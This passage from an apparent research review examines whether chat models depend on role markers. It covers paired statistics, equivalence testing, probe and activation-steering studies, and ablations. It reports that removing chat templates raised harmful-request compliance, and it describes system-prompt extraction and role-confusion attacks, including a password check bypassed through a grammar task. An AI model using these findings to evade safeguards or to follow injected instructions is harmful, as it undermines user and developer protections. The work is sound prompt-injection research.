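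If deleting the role markers makes no difference to a model's behaviour, we can conclude that the model wasn't relying on them only if it had no other way to work out the roles. Papers can easily leave this premise unstated. Edelman and colleagues describe a way of tracking roles from content that works equally well without markers. For example, short instructions probably come from a user, and blocks of JSON probably come from a tool. A model could use the markers when they are present and these redundant cues when they aren't, so its behaviour would stay the same after the deletion even though it had been relying on the markers. To test for this, the experimenter needs prompts in which the marker and the content point to different roles.

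### Statistics for paired prompts

The format effect and the role effect both compare two versions of the same conversation, so the analysis should keep each pair together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas, mainly for comparing two models but also with competing prompts in mind. If $d_i$ is the difference for conversation $i$ and $\bar d$ is the mean difference, the standard error is

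$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2},$$

and the 95 per cent confidence interval is $\bar d \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$.

Suppose an experimenter runs 200 conversations, once as structured prompts and once as flat text, and records whether the model ignores an embedded command. The model ignores it in 100 of the structured prompts and 80 of the flat ones. In 30 conversations it ignores the command only in the structured version, and in 10 only in the flat version. The other 160 have the same outcome in both. The format effect is (30 − 10)/200, or 10 points, with a standard error of 3.1 points, so the 95% interval is 10 plus or minus about 6. Treating the same data as two unrelated samples would widen it to plus or minus almost 10, because some conversations are easy for the model in both versions and others are hard in both. Pairing removes that variation without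 requiring extra runs, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it for comparisons in general.

For yes-or-no outcomes like these, the McNemar test uses only the pairs that changed. With $b$ changes in one direction and $c$ in the other, it calculates

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{30 - 10}{\sqrt{40}} \approx 3.16,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0016. If the markers made no difference on average, a split this uneven would be very unlikely. When few pairs change, this approximation can slightly overstate the evidence. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-p" version, which takes the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split. Its rate of false positives stayed below the nominal 5 per cent in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. In this example it gives 0.0015,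 so the choice doesn't matter.

Now suppose 20 conversations change in each direction. The mean effect and $z$ are both zero, but 40 of the 200 responses are different. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calls the share of changed results "churn", and found a lot of it when comparing language models with compressed versions. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had identical accuracy, they got different questions right. A paper on role markers should therefore report the changes in each direction as well as the mean. The markers might make the model more cautious with some commands and less cautious with others, and a mean of zero would hide this.

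Some responses would change even without an ablation, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The experimenter can estimate how many by running the structured prompts twice and comparing the results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of null test in its design. If each response had an 11 per cent chance of departing from the usual result for its prompt, two runs of the same prompt would disagree about 20 per cent of the time. In that case, finding that 40 of 200 responses changed after the markers were deleted would be no evidence that the deletion had any effect.

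Collecting several responses to each prompt reduces this noise. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, averaging two responses cuts the variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half. More responses can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier results, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and can increase the differences between questions.

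These calculations also assume that the conversations are independent. Researchers often produce 200 prompts by writing 20 and rewording each ten times. If the model always treated the ten versions alike, the data would contain only 20 independent observations, and the interval of plus or minus 6 points should be about plus or minus 19. Calculating the error from whole groups of related prompts corrects for this. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

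### Claims of no effect

A paper that reports no format effect needs an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. With ten conversations, almost any model would appear not to rely on role markers. No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can rule out effects large enough to matter, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. Before collecting data, the experimenter chooses an equivalence margin $\delta$, such as 5 points. The null hypothesis is then that the true effect is at least $\delta$ in either direction, rather than zero, and the experimenter can claim equivalence only by rejecting it.

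The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against an effect of $\delta$ or more and one against an effect of $-\delta$ or less, and both must succeed. At the 5 per cent level, this happens exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, as *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains. In the example with 20 changes in each direction, that interval runs from −5.2 to 5.2 points, so the experimenter can claim equivalence within 10 points but not within 5, even though the observed effect is zero.

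Lakens notes that combining this procedure with an ordinary test for a difference gives four possible outcomes. With a margin of 5 points, the 30-to-10 split shows a difference and fails the equivalence test. The even split is undetermined, because the data neither show an effect nor rule out one that matters. With 2,000 conversations and the same share of changes in each direction, the interval would shrink to less than 2 points either way and establish equivalence. A study can also find both a difference and equivalence. If model C's 2-point format effect came from 10,000 pairs with 20 per cent churn, the 95 per cent interval would be about 1.1 to 2.9 points, so the effect would be real but too small to matter by the experimenter's own standard.

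The number of pairs needed depends on the margin and the churn. For an 80 per cent chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points, when churn is 20 per cent and the true effect is zero, Lakens's formula gives 686 pairs. Singh uses a similar formula that gives 495, but it doesn't account for both one-sided tests having to succeed, so 495 pairs would give only about a 60 per cent chance. Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs, and narrowing it from 5 points to 2 means nearly 4,300 are needed.

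A wide margin is attractive because it takes fewer resources to test, and Lakens suggests that researchers with no better standard can use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. That is a poor standard for prompt injection, where small rates can matter. If deleting the markers raised the rate of following malicious commands from 1 to 4 per cent, the effect would fall within a 5-point margin, but an assistant reading thousands of emails would follow four times as many malicious commands. The margin should be based on how much harm the experimenter is willing to accept, and the paper should state it along with the result. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had a margin declared in advance.

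## What changed when the markers were removed

Five studies ran chat models with and without their chat templates, using the same weights, and all five found differences. They measured refusals, the models' descriptions of themselves, confidence, mathematical accuracy and the ability to find a sentence in a long text. Each prompt contained only one request, so the results show how much behaviour depends on the chat format, but not whether the models can tell different parties apart.

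### Refusals of harmful requests

Budathoki and colleagues took 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and had another model write five requests for each. A classifier then judged whether each response carried out the request. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of responses that did, for three chat models in the five formats described earlier.

| Format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
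|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| "w/o BOS/EOT" | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| "w/o Role Tags" | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| "Non-chat" | 35.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 |
| "Raw Query" | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

All three models complied least often when requests used the full template. With the raw query, Llama's compliance rate almost tripled and Qwen's nearly doubled. Gemma's rose by only 2.9 percentage points, which could be chance. If the two formats are treated as separate samples, the 95 per cent interval for that rise would be about plus or minus 2.3 points if all 1,600 requests were independent, and 5.2 points if the five requests for each behaviour always had the same outcome.

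On a second benchmark, SORRY-Bench, changing from the chat template to the non-chat format also raised the rate, from 26.7 to 35.2 per cent for Llama, from 16.0 to 19.9 for Gemma and from 36.3 to 44.9 for Qwen. These increases are smaller than the ones on HarmBench, so the size of the format effect depends on the test even for a single behaviour.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate refusal with the role tokens and with the change from the user's turn to the assistant's. That would be unsurprising, since developers use conversations in the chat format to teach models to refuse. But it would also lead us to expect the most compliance when every marker is gone, and Qwen complied less often with the raw query, which has no markers (32.1 per cent), than it did without role tags (48.8 per cent).

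Partial removal can raise attack success more than full removal because an attack succeeds only if the model both responds to the request and complies with it. Deleting the role tags may make the model less likely to refuse, while any tokens that remain at the ends of messages still show that the request is over and a reply is due. Nothing follows a raw query, so the model may continue the request or write more like it, and the classifier wouldn't count either as a success. Suppose Qwen complied with 51 per cent of the requests it responded to in either format. If it responded to 96 per cent of requests without role tags and 63 per cent of raw queries, its attack success rates would be 49 and 32 per cent, close to the actual rates.

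Another possible cause is Qwen's default system message. The raw query omits it, but a prompt that has lost only its role tags may still contain it. Gemma's template adds no such message, and Gemma's rates vary least between formats, although one model is little evidence. An experimenter could separate these explanations by counting how many responses address the request at all and by testing a raw query with the system message restored.

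The table also shows that a model's apparent dependence on its markers varies with the test used. Qwen is the most sensitive of the three models to the loss of role tags, with a rise of 31 points against Llama's 10, but Llama is the most sensitive to the raw query, with a rise of 24 points against Qwen's 14.

### How models describe themselves

Chat models often answer questions about themselves with disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) investigated how much of this comes from the model's weights and how much from the template. The study used eight pairs of open models with one to nine billion parameters, each pairing a base model with the chat model its developer made from it.

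Each model responded ten times to each of ten prompts that invited it to talk about itself. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, recorded whether each response contained a disclaimer about the model's experience or abilities, and whether it contained experiential language, such as "I feel" or "I wonder". It also scored the amount of self-reference from 0 to 2.

| Condition | Disclaimers | Experiential language | Self-reference score |
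|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% | 0.72 |
| Chat model, plain text | 36% | 15% | 1.27 |
| Chat model, chat template | 53% | 1% | 1.90 |

On plain text, the base and chat models differ only in their weights, so post-training accounts for a 24-point rise in disclaimers. Adding the chat template to the chat model accounts for another 17 points. The study didn't test base models with the template, so we can't tell whether it would raise disclaimers in a model that had never learned to use it.

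Chat models, however, used experiential language most on plain text, almost three times as often as the base models did. When Maczan asked Gemma 2 9B what it feels like to be itself, it said it has no feelings when the template was present, but described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" when it wasn't. Removing the template therefore doesn't turn a chat model back into its base model. Post-training seems to have made the models readier to talk about themselves in both ways, while the template suppresses the experiential language.

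Disclaimers fell and experiential language rose in all eight chat models. Some of the drop in disclaimers may reflect the lower self-reference score, since a response that hardly mentions the model leaves little to disclaim. The lower score can't explain the rise in experiential language. The judge's labels for disclaimers matched a human's on all 87 responses used to check them, but Maczan gives no such figure for experiential language, which is harder to judge.

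Maczan then tried to reproduce the template's effect by changing the models' activations directly. For each of three chat models, Maczan took the average activations in a middle layer when the model was disclaiming and subtracted the average when it was not. This gives a list of numbers called a direction. Maczan then added the direction to the activations at every token the model generated, or subtracted it, which is a form of activation steering. The table shows the percentage of responses with disclaimers.

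| Model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 53 | 52 | 70 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52 | 75 | 75 | 90 | 65 |

With the direction added, all three models disclaimed at least as often on plain text as they normally did with the template. The experimenter adds the same numbers at every generated token, so they carry no information about who wrote which part of the prompt. Restoring this behaviour therefore doesn't require restoring any role information. The result doesn't show that the template works through this direction, because anything that made the models disclaim more would also have closed the gap between plain text and the template.

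The control for this experiment was a random direction of the same size. It had little effect on Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 points, and Maczan has no confirmed explanation. Subtracting the real direction lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, so that drop is no evidence that the direction is special. The 30-point rise when the real direction was added is better evidence, because the random direction lowered the rate.

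### Confidence and multiple-choice accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it is 80 per cent confident, it should be right about 80 per cent of the time. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured calibration under the same three conditions as Maczan. They tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

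They took the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter as its confidence in that option. They then sorted the $N$ predictions into ten bins $B_m$ by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the average accuracy and confidence in a bin. An error of zero means that the two match in every bin.

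Adding the template raised both accuracy and calibration error in all six chat models, by an average of 1.1 and 2.74 percentage points respectively. Post-training had much larger effects, adding 3.7 points of accuracy and 13.1 points of calibration error without the template. The template's effect on calibration error ranged from 0.2 points in Qwen3 4B to 4.9 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for an effect of the markers, because the two prompts also differ in wording. The flat one introduces "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", while the structured one is an instruction to answer the question. The test also appears to be small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracy scores are exact multiples of 1/285, which would fit a test of five questions from each of the 57 subjects. If there were 285 questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered one more correctly with the template, and Qwen3 4B,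 which gained the most, answered nine more correctly.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly how confident they were. In one method, they showed the model an answer, asked whether it was true and took the probability of "true" as its confidence. In the other two, the model gave a percentage or chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Across six models and three methods, the template raised calibration error in 12 of the 18 comparisons with the flat prompt and lowered it in the other six. When the models gave percentages, the template lowered the error by 13.6 points in Llama 3.1 8B and raised it by 20.0 points in Llama 3.1 70B. The two models use the same markers, so neither the markers nor the way of asking can explain why the error fell in one and rose in the other.

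### Mathematics

The template had the opposite effect on accuracy in a mathematics test. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) ran the test to choose a prompt for *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, a study of whether models improve when they skip or repeat some of their layers. They gave six chat models the same 200 questions with and without the template. The prompt asked for only the final answer in a LaTeX box, included one worked example, "What is 1+1?", and ended with the word "Answer". The models could generate at most 50 tokens, and a response without a box counted as wrong.

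The template lowered accuracy in all six models, by between 0.5 and 39 points, as the first two columns of figures show. The last two columns come from a larger test on 10,000 questions, in which Westerhoff and colleagues compared the same flat prompt with four differently worded structured prompts. The final column shows each model's highest score from those four. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

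| Model | Flat, 200 questions | Same wording with template, 200 questions | Flat, 10,000 questions | Best other wording with template, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 19.3 |

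Qwen3-32B scored 40 per cent without a template and 1 per cent with one, but its score with a template rose to 51 per cent when the wording changed. The drop therefore doesn't seem to reflect a loss of ability. Llama's 18-point deficit also disappeared with the new wording. The two tests with templates used different grading software, and choosing the best of four wordings favours the template a little, but neither could plausibly explain Qwen's rise from 1 to 51 per cent.

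The likely cause is the 50-token limit, which can cut off a response before it reaches the answer. When a flat prompt ends with "Answer", the natural continuation is the answer. With the template, the same word ends the user's message and the model begins a new turn. Chat models tend to explain before they answer in such a turn. In the larger test, one structured prompt asked for a boxed answer but gave no example. Qwen3-8B left out the box in 91 per cent of its responses and scored 5.1 per cent. When Westerhoff and colleagues kept the request and wrote the beginning of the assistant's response, every response had a box and the score rose to 31.6 per cent.

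The token limit also held back Qwen3-32B on flat prompts. On the hardest fifth of the questions, it failed to give a boxed answer three times out of four and scored 5.6 per cent. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 37.0 per cent. The test therefore measured how quickly a model reaches an answer as well as whether it can work one out.

This helps explain why the mathematics results differ from those on MMLU. For MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the word "Answer" at the start of the assistant's turn and read the probabilities of the four answer letters as the next token. The models couldn't write explanations, so they couldn't run out of tokens.

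The 200-question comparison has two smaller problems. For three of the models (Qwen1.5-MoE and the two Qwen2.5 models), the structured version also has a system message that the flat one lacks. For Qwen3-8B, the difference is a single question, so "lower in all six" overstates how consistent the effect is.

Templates can also lower scores in models that have had no chat training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that one Qwen2.5-Math base model averaged 33.1 per cent across five mathematics tests with no template and 24.2 per cent with Qwen's chat template. The paper suggests that these models were pretrained on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the flat prompt more like their training data than the templated one.

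### Finding a sentence in a long text

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, an experimenter hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. The sentence might be that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, ran this test on eight chat models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They tested each model 400 times, combining 20 text lengths with 20 positions for the sentence. The score, recall, is the share of the sentence's keywords that appear in the response.

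The structured prompt put the text and question in the user's turn and the opening words of a reply in the assistant's turn. The flat prompt had the same words without the role markers. All eight models had higher recall with the flat prompt, by 0.2 to 14.6 percentage points. Llama 2 13B, for example, scored 95.8 per cent with the flat prompt and 92.1 per cent with the structured one. The largest difference was in a model with a 32,000-token context window, which scored 99.3 per cent with the flat prompt and 84.7 per cent with the structured one.

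The flat prompts show that chat models could still retrieve information after post-training, even though they often did worse than their base models with the template. Results from the template alone would make it look as though post-training had damaged this ability. Comparing the two formats helps distinguish a missing ability from one that a model has but doesn't fully use in a chat.

Wang and colleagues propose an explanation that does involve roles. They think models learn during fine-tuning to give less weight to text marked as the user's. They argue that the model already knows the answers to many training examples from pretraining, so it can answer well without paying much attention to what the user supplied. By their measure, only 10 to 23 per cent of the instructions in three popular training datasets depended on the user's text.

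To test this, they compared the models' attention in the two formats. As the model began its answer, it attended less to the user's text in structured prompts than to the same words in flat ones. However, they compared only one attention head, one of many parallel units in a layer, and chose the head that gave the user's text the most attention in the flat prompt. A head chosen for a high value in one condition will tend to have a lower value in another, so this choice probably exaggerates the difference. The shift also appeared in Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models on texts short enough for them to recall perfectly, so it doesn't always impair retrieval.

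Wang and colleagues then increased the attention that two Llama 2 models gave to the user's text. Recall rose from 99.2 to 99.4 per cent in the 7B model, closing about a third of the gap with the flat prompt, and from 92.1 to 93.8 per cent in the 13B model, closing just under half. They had used results on this same test to choose how much to increase attention, so the true gain may be smaller. Both models got slightly worse on DROP, a reading test that requires arithmetic and sorting. Attention to the user's text is therefore at best part of the explanation, as they acknowledge.

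Their attempted remedy gives better evidence that a marker can acquire this kind of effect from training data. They added a new special token to those training instructions that depended on the user's text, and later added it to every test prompt. For Llama 2 7B trained on one dataset, recall was 70 per cent with this method and 34 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. On another dataset, recall was slightly lower with the new method, at 97.3 per cent compared with 98.5 per cent. The new token doesn't identify a speaker, but models can learn to process text differently when it is present. Role markers could similarly become associated with the kinds of text that happen to surround them in training.

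These results don't establish a role effect for the user marker, because the study never tested the same document under a system or tool marker.

### Why one explanation does not fit all the results

Together, the studies are good evidence that a chat model's behaviour often depends on whether the chat format is present. The markers may make a model behave like an assistant, which refuses, adds disclaimers and explains itself before answering, while without them it is more likely to continue the text. This hypothesis would fit many of the results, including the higher attack success rates on flat prompts, the experiential language and the boxed answers that appear within 50 tokens.

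It doesn't predict the calibration results, where the template's effect had different signs in two sizes of Llama 3.1. It also doesn't predict whether a template will help or harm Qwen3-32B at mathematics, since that depended on the wording of the prompt. The effect of a format on one task is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, and averaging these effects across models can hide large changes in opposite directions.

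The effect can reverse when the same model is trained further. Budathoki and colleagues distilled Llama 3.2 3B, training it on harmless instructions in the chat format with a larger Llama model as the teacher. This made it much less safe. Here are its attack success rates on HarmBench before and after distillation, in per cent.

| Format | Original Llama 3.2 3B | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
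| Chat template | 12.2 | 39.8 |
| "w/o BOS/EOT" | 16.4 | 25.8 |
| "w/o Role Tags" | 22.3 | 24.8 |
| "Non-chat" | 35.4 | 42.6 |
| "Raw Query" | 35.7 | 39.8 |

Deleting the role tags raised the original model's compliance rate by 10 percentage points and lowered the distilled model's by 15. The distilled model's rate with the full template, 39.8 per cent, may be unusually high, because two versions trained with other loss functions scored about 26 per cent. If we take the 39.8 per cent at face value, the distilled model complied equally often with the full template and with no markers at all, so a test of only those two formats would have found no effect of format.

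## Why unchanged behaviour does not show that markers are ignored

Suppose an experimenter flattens 2,000 conversations and the model's behaviour stays well inside the equivalence margin. This shows that deleting the markers made no important difference in those conversations, but it doesn't show that the model ignores markers when they are present. A model that normally uses them may perform just as well by relying on redundant cues once the markers are gone.

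### Redundant cues

Linguists have met the same problem with word order. Word order in an English sentence shows who did what to whom, but readers often don't need it. Most people would guess from the words "chopped", "chef" and "onion" alone that the chef did the chopping. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) defines a grammatical cue as redundant if readers can recover the intended meaning without it. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024) compares language models' predictions on normal and scrambled sentences, and finds that predictions changed less when word order carried less information. They almost never changed on a test of whether film reviews are positive. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, predictions for the normal and scrambled versions agreed little better than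 chance when word order was informative.

Role markers are redundant in much the same way, because a message's content and position usually suggest who wrote it. *The Illusion of Role Separation* identifies the delimiter tokens and the order of the messages as the two dependable signals that separate system text from user text in a Llama 3 prompt. Models can also use the type of task or the text's distance from the start of the prompt, but these need not match the role. Flattening a prompt removes the delimiters and leaves the other three signals more or less intact.

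*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from philosophy to explain why removing one cause at a time can mislead. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and either rock would break it. If only one rock were removed, the other would still break the bottle, so removing one at a time would make it seem that neither matters. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's makes a difference only if hers is missing. Researchers have found backup components in language models that work like Billy's rock in this variant. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of components that were fully redundant at the same moment, as in the first example, and notes that several causes more often add up, so each has a measurable effect.

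Role cues might combine in either way. The table shows three invented models that must decide whether a message came from the user or from a tool. Model D goes only by writing style. Model E adds up its evidence, so that

$$\log\frac{P(\text{user})}{P(\text{tool})} = m + s,$$

where $m$ is 3 for a user marker, −3 for a tool marker and 0 for no marker, and $s$ is 4 for text that reads like a user's and 0 for neutral text. Model F follows the marker whenever there is one and falls back on style when there isn't. The figures are the probability, in per cent, that each model takes the message to be the user's.

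| Model | User marker, user style | No marker, user style | Tool marker, user style | User marker, neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (style only) | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 50.0 |
| E (adds both) | 99.9 | 98.2 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| F (style as backup) | 99.9 | 98.2 | 0.1 | 99.9 |

A flat-text ablation on ordinary conversations compares only the first two columns. They differ by at most 1.7 points, so with enough data all three models would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, even though D never uses the marker and F follows it completely. More conversations of the same kind wouldn't reveal this difference between the models, which appears only when the cues conflict or the text is neutral.

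### What role probes find without the markers

Ye and colleagues built role probes that show how much role information can remain in a real model's activations. They trained the probes on the same text for every role, using 250 web passages of 1,024 tokens for each model, so the probes could learn only from the effect of the markers.

A probe takes a token's activations $h$ and calculates a probability for each role $r$,

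$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{k} e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}},$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constants $b$. Ye and colleagues left out the activations of the markers themselves, so the probe had to work from the marker's effect on the words. They also padded the prompts with random filler, because some templates put the visible answer after the reasoning and the probe could otherwise have learned to go by position. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new neutral passages and could also recognise the roles in real conversations.

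They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes, in which a user asks two questions and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, reasons and answers. They ran the conversation with the correct markers, with no markers, and with all of it inside one pair of user markers. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that the probe assigned to each text's original role.

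| Original role of the text | Correct markers | No markers | All marked as user text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| User's questions | 74 | 75 | 82 |
| Assistant's answers | 96 | 92 | 92 |

Deleting the markers changed these figures by 4 points at most. The markers must still affect the model's activations, because the probe learned from passages that differed only in their markers and it worked on new passages of that kind. In the tomato conversation, the writing was enough to produce nearly the same activations without them. Reasoning in gpt-oss-20b has a clipped, distinctive style, with phrases like "The user wants", and the probe gave it only a 2 per cent probability of being user text even when user markers surrounded it.

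This was a single conversation, and gpt-oss-20b is an unusually good subject. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer clearly separated reasoning. They therefore repeated the test on four models with 200 real conversations. Each model first rewrote the assistant's replies in its own style. This time they put the whole conversation inside tool markers. The figures are average probabilities for the users' messages, in per cent.

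| Model | "User", with user markers | "User", with tool markers | "Tool", with tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

In all four models, the text still had a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's, so the other cues clearly outweighed the marker, but they did not cancel its effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the tool marker cut the odds that the text was the user's from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. This change is easy to overlook when it is expressed as a drop of 12 percentage points. The odds are rough because they come from averages. Style may not fully explain the high probabilities, because many of the conversations had two turns, and a question followed by an answer still looks like a conversation inside a tool result.

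Ye and colleagues found that position was a strong cue for system text. They removed all the markers from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system prompt 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, the probe gave that prompt a probability of about 5 per cent of being system text, while unmarked text at the beginning came close to 100 per cent. The system message comes first in most prompts, so a model that relies on position will usually identify it correctly, and flattening the prompt won't reveal that reliance.

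### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), researchers removed grammatical information from a model's activations and measured how much its word predictions worsened. How easily a probe could read a property poorly predicted whether the model needed it.

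Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that reads whether Gemma 2 9B represents a statement as true. They broke the activations down into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features switched the model's answer between "True" and "False" in up to 27 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for features that only the probe used and 1 per cent for random ones. When they repeated the test with five random seeds, the figures for shared and probe-only features were closer, at 10.5 and 5.9 per cent, so the probe-only features did have some effect on the answer.

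An 83 per cent reading for unmarked reasoning doesn't prove that the model treats the text as its own reasoning, because the marker and the writing style could affect separate features that the probe adds together. Ye and colleagues have some evidence that their readings are related to behaviour. On 160 prompts with conflicting system and user instructions, the balance between the probe's "system" and "user" readings predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prompt length in tokens scored 0.59. However, this is a correlation, and something else could cause both the reading and the model's choice.

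Changing the activations and observing the behaviour gives stronger evidence. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote neutral descriptions of 49 to 65 tokens, with no instructions, role names, "I" or "you". They placed each description in an assistant, user or system message and asked the model who had written it. In 13 of 25 open models, the activations distinguished the assistant version from the other two. Seven of those 13 models could also identify their own messages, while none of the other 12 could.

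For six of the seven, Li and colleagues then tested whether the model needed this difference in its activations. In each layer they found the eight directions along which the assistant's version of a text differed most from the user's version. Where $x$ is the activation for the assistant's version, $y$ is the activation at the same place in the user's version, and $B$ holds the eight directions, they made the replacement

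$$x \leftarrow x + (yB - xB)B^{\top}.$$

This edit copies the user's values along those directions and changes nothing else. Afterwards, the models claimed their own messages at most 7 per cent of the time. Changing eight random directions moved the rate by no more than 15 points, and the models could still report the last number in the message. The reverse edit, which gave a user's message the assistant's values, made models claim the message, but it closed anywhere from 9 to 126 per cent of the original gap.

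Before the edit, gpt-oss-20b, one of the six models, attributed 77 per cent of its own messages to itself, although only the template's formatting distinguished them from the others. So it does use markers when style doesn't distinguish the messages. An ablation on the tomato conversation alone would not have shown this, because style seemed to decide everything there.

Interventions on activations can fail in the same way as ablations on prompts. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) explains that if a model stores the same information twice and uses only one copy, changing the other copy has no effect. Li and colleagues avoided this problem because their edit changed the answers, but an edit that changed nothing would have been hard to interpret.

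Li and colleagues also found a redundant cue inside a template. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to earlier assistant messages. When they left out only this block, the probability that the model claimed its own messages fell from 79 to 10 per cent. (With reasoning switched on, it still claimed 63 per cent.) An experimenter who deleted the role words but left the empty block might therefore find no change and conclude that the model ignores its markers, even though one of them was still in the prompt.

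### What models learn in place of the markers

Training that appears to teach models about roles may instead teach them the redundant cues. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model described earlier refused almost equally often whichever message contained the sentence telling it to ignore its constraints, so it had probably learned to distrust that sentence wherever it appeared.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, with no attacks among them. Each example had a task in the system message and an ambiguous text in the user message, which the model was supposed to treat as material for the task. The training seemed to work. The model withstood 90 per cent of one set of attempts to extract its system prompt, up from 10 per cent before training.

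They then swapped the contents of the two messages. A model that followed the markers would have changed its output, because the old instruction was now only user text. The paper reports that the outputs stayed largely the same, but gives no figure. The model had apparently learned which types of task tend to appear in system messages, and it carried out those tasks wherever it found them. In one case, the system message told it to check for a password, and the user asked it to check the grammar of the words "Access Granted". It did the grammar check, which was similar to tasks in its training data, and so printed the words that should have required the password.

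Adding swapped examples to the training data raised the defence's success rate on another set of extraction attempts from 33 to 96 per cent. But the retrained model had a different weakness, which appeared when the researchers put general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before the main instruction. In a simplified test, the system message asked whether the user's text contained a password, and the user's text tried to make the reply begin with another word, such as "apple", instead of "Yes" or "No". The model was always right when the instruction came first, but its accuracy fell below 50 per cent after the first insertions.

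The extra sentences had a meaning of their own, so they might have distracted the model. Two tests ruled this out. One replaced the sentences with "empty" tokens, such as line breaks, and the other left the text untouched but raised the position numbers of the instruction's tokens. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the instruction as privileged as its distance from the start increased, even though the system and user markers were present and correct throughout. The paper suggests that models are good at picking out the first tokens of a text because of their pretraining, in which chat delimiters are rare.

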